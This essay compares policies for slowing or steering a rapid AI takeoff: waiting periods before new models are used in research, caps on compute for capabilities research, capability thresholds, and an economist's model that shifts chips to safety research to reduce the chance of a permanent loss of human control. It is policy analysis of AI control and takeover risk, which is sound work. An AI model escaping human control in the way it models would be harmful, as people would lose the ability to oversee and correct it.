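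A waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the research itself with every new model. Suppose each model takes 12 months of work at today's speed, and using it doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the next four models arrive after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months. If the company must wait two months before using each model, it spends those months working at half the speed it could have reached, and so loses one month. The four models then arrive after 12, 19, 23 and 25.5 months, each delayed a month more than the one before.

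The effect of a waiting period also depends on how much each model speeds up research. If a new model makes research only 10% faster, a two-month wait delays research by less than six days. Waiting periods would therefore have achieved very little in 2023, but they become more useful as AI does more of the research.

Lifland stresses that his medians come from wide ranges. For the longer wait, he also assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements and using each immediately. The 14-day estimates assume the wait continues throughout the takeoff, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

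A wait at one company also can't delay the frontier by more than that company's lead. If Anthropic would reach a milestone two weeks before its nearest rival but waits four weeks, the rival will get there first, only two weeks after Anthropic would have. A law that bound every American company would solve this problem within the United States, but Chinese companies could still use the time to catch up.

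Even the longest of these delays is far shorter than the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. The United States doesn't lead China by that much, so he concludes that success probably requires an international agreement. The immediate pause he wants is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

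Lifland's fallback is close to what Amodei wants now, so they disagree mainly about what to try first. Pausing before negotiating could convince China that the offer is genuine, but it would use up some of the American lead. Amodei says little about international coordination in his essay, and Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough. It might be if alignment takes only another year or two, as Amodei has suggested, but his plan has no obvious way to provide the time if alignment takes ten years.

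### Waiting periods and limits on computing power

Governments could also limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would gain about a year, which would make it more powerful than a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The size of the gain would vary with how much research speed depends on chips.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power it uses. Halving capabilities research's share of computing power then cuts its speed to 71% of what it was. In his main example, where companies double their total computing power every six months, this lengthens an 18-month takeoff to 22.1 months. That delay of about four months is close to Lifland's estimate for a 60- to 90-day wait. By the same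 formula, cutting the share from 50% to 15% delays the end of the takeoff by a little over seven months.

A cap that cuts capabilities research from 50% to 15% of a company's computing power also frees 35 of every 100 chips for customers or safety research. A waiting period doesn't free any chips, but it gives people time to study a new model before the company uses it to help build the next one, and safety researchers can use that time to test whether their methods still work.

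The two rules are open to different kinds of cheating. Under a waiting period, inspectors must check which model the company's research agents are running on, and someone has to decide when a new version is different enough to count as a new model. Under a cap, inspectors must check what the chips are being used for. Gan cites work suggesting that cloud providers can tell training from inference, but safety research is much harder to tell from capabilities research, so a company could relabel some capabilities research as safety research. Ending the rules also carries different risks. If a government lifted a 15% cap, capabilities researchers could have more than three times as many chips overnight, while ending a waiting period would at most give them access to a model a few months sooner.

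Governments could slow capabilities research and expand safety work at the same time. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, as well as limits on the models that companies use in research.

Amodei has more confidence in a third approach, in which governments block models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Altman and Brockman would let companies pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Lifland prefers caps for now. He accepts that governments should have the power to block a dangerous model, but he thinks judgments about risk will inevitably be contested because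 the science of assessing it is so immature.

There is a strong reason to start with caps or waiting periods, since an inspector can count chips or days without knowing whether a model is aligned. But they restrict a well-understood model as much as a frightening one. Thresholds would make more sense if tests of alignment become reliable.

### Where the chips for safety should come from

Gan uses a model to examine whether a company that wants more computing power for safety should take it from capabilities research, which slows AI down, or from customers. Taking it from customers is a form of steering, since every new capability still arrives on the same date.

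The model follows one company from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the arrival of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the company puts 50% of its computing power into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Research speeds up as the company's AI improves, and for the same number of chips it is ten times as fast at the end as at the start.

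Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger. Half of what safety researchers learn at full speed, such as what they learn by watching models in use, needs no dedicated chips. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of chips, so raising that share from 5% to 20% doubles this half and makes S grow 50% faster.

The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At each moment, the hazard (the chance per month that this happens, if it hasn't already) is

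(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of each step up to a more capable one. Slower progress means more months at each level, which increases the total danger from h but not from k. It also gives S more time to grow. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard.

If H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same model, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard lasting a year, which makes H 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe about 11%. Gan sets H at 1.39 for a takeoff at full speed, which gives a 75% chance. He took this figure from an example by the AI Futures Project and doesn't present it as an estimate of the real risk.

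He then looks for the safest plan that stays within two limits. Customers can't lose more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would get during a full-speed takeoff, and no capability can arrive more than 12 months late. The value of services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them, so customers lose relatively little from the first chips taken away and more from each one after that. The table shows plans in which customers give up all the extra chips and capabilities research keeps its 50%.

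| Plan | Safety's share | Customers' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| The same extra share for safety throughout | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| A large extra share at first, then none | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| An extra share that shrinks step by step | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | Less than 17% at first, rising to 45% | 51.0% |

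Customers give up the same amount under each of the last three plans, but doing the extra safety work early is better. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less at the start, when the company has fewer chips and its models are less useful.

When Gan also let the company cut capabilities research, the best plan he found lowered the risk only from 51.0% to 50.1%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the early safety work paid for by customers cuts it to 14%. With either full-speed risk, that work cuts H by nearly half.

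Slowing capabilities adds so little because it also makes customers worse off. Moving a chip to safety research from capabilities research reduces the danger 25% more than moving one from customers, because safety knowledge gets more time to grow. But customers then have to wait longer for better models. If the company gives them the capabilities researchers' chips once the takeoff is over, they also have to wait longer for that computing power. Taking chips from capabilities research then removes about a quarter less danger per unit of service lost than taking them from customers. If customers could never use those chips, taking them from capabilities research removes about a third more.

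### Whether Gan's result favours steering

The result depends heavily on the limit of 11.5%. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe under the best plans Gan found with higher limits on what customers can lose. The last two columns differ in whether customers can use the capabilities researchers' chips after the takeoff.

| Services customers can lose | Customers give up all the chips | Company can also slow capabilities, and customers can use its chips later | Company can also slow capabilities, but customers can't use its chips later |
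|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Under the loosest limit, slowing capabilities can halve the remaining risk while delaying no capability by more than about five months. Someone who believed there was a 75% chance of losing control of AI would surely accept more than an 11.5% loss of chatbot and coding services. The model's results are therefore a reason to start with steering, which gives up little, and to slow capabilities as well if the danger is anywhere near that large.

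Gan also built a strong effect of delay into the model by setting the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. A pause is therefore safer in this model than the best steering plan under the 11.5% limit, though customers would lose far more. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumed, slowing capabilities would by itself raise the risk, because people would spend longer with dangerous models and learn little in that time.

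Companies may also divide their chips differently from the company in the model. Gan calculates that taking chips from capabilities research is better value whenever it uses more than 64% of the total, whatever customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true share for capabilities research could be below 64%. But if the two figures are close, by his rule Anthropic should slow capabilities. The company has started to do so by moving staff out of its pretraining and reinforcement learning teams, though the model doesn't include staff.

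Leaving people out makes the early safety work look easier than it would be. The best steering plan immediately raises safety's share of the chips from 5% to more than a third. Someone would need good experiments to run on those chips, but Open Philanthropy found surprisingly few excellent safety projects that needed funding. AI agents could use many of the chips, though probably not all, on problems that already have good tests.

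The advice to act early also assumes that knowledge gained from weaker models is equally useful for stronger ones. Amodei doubts this was true in 2023. In Gan's model, acting early stops being best only if people learn more than about three times as much from a month of safety research at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning. That seems quite possible if the most dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models. Safety research could also undermine the plan if it made models more capable, because dangerous models would then arrive sooner.

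Competition affects both options. The model has one company and represents its rivals only by the 12-month deadline, although Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months. Steering has an advantage under competition, because a company that takes chips away from serving customers doesn't fall behind in capabilities. But it may lose those customers to a rival, along with the money they would have provided for its next chips. In the model, its computing power keeps growing regardless. A law that set a minimum safety share for every company would remove most of that disadvantage, and American companies could obey it without slowing their capabilities research relative to China's.
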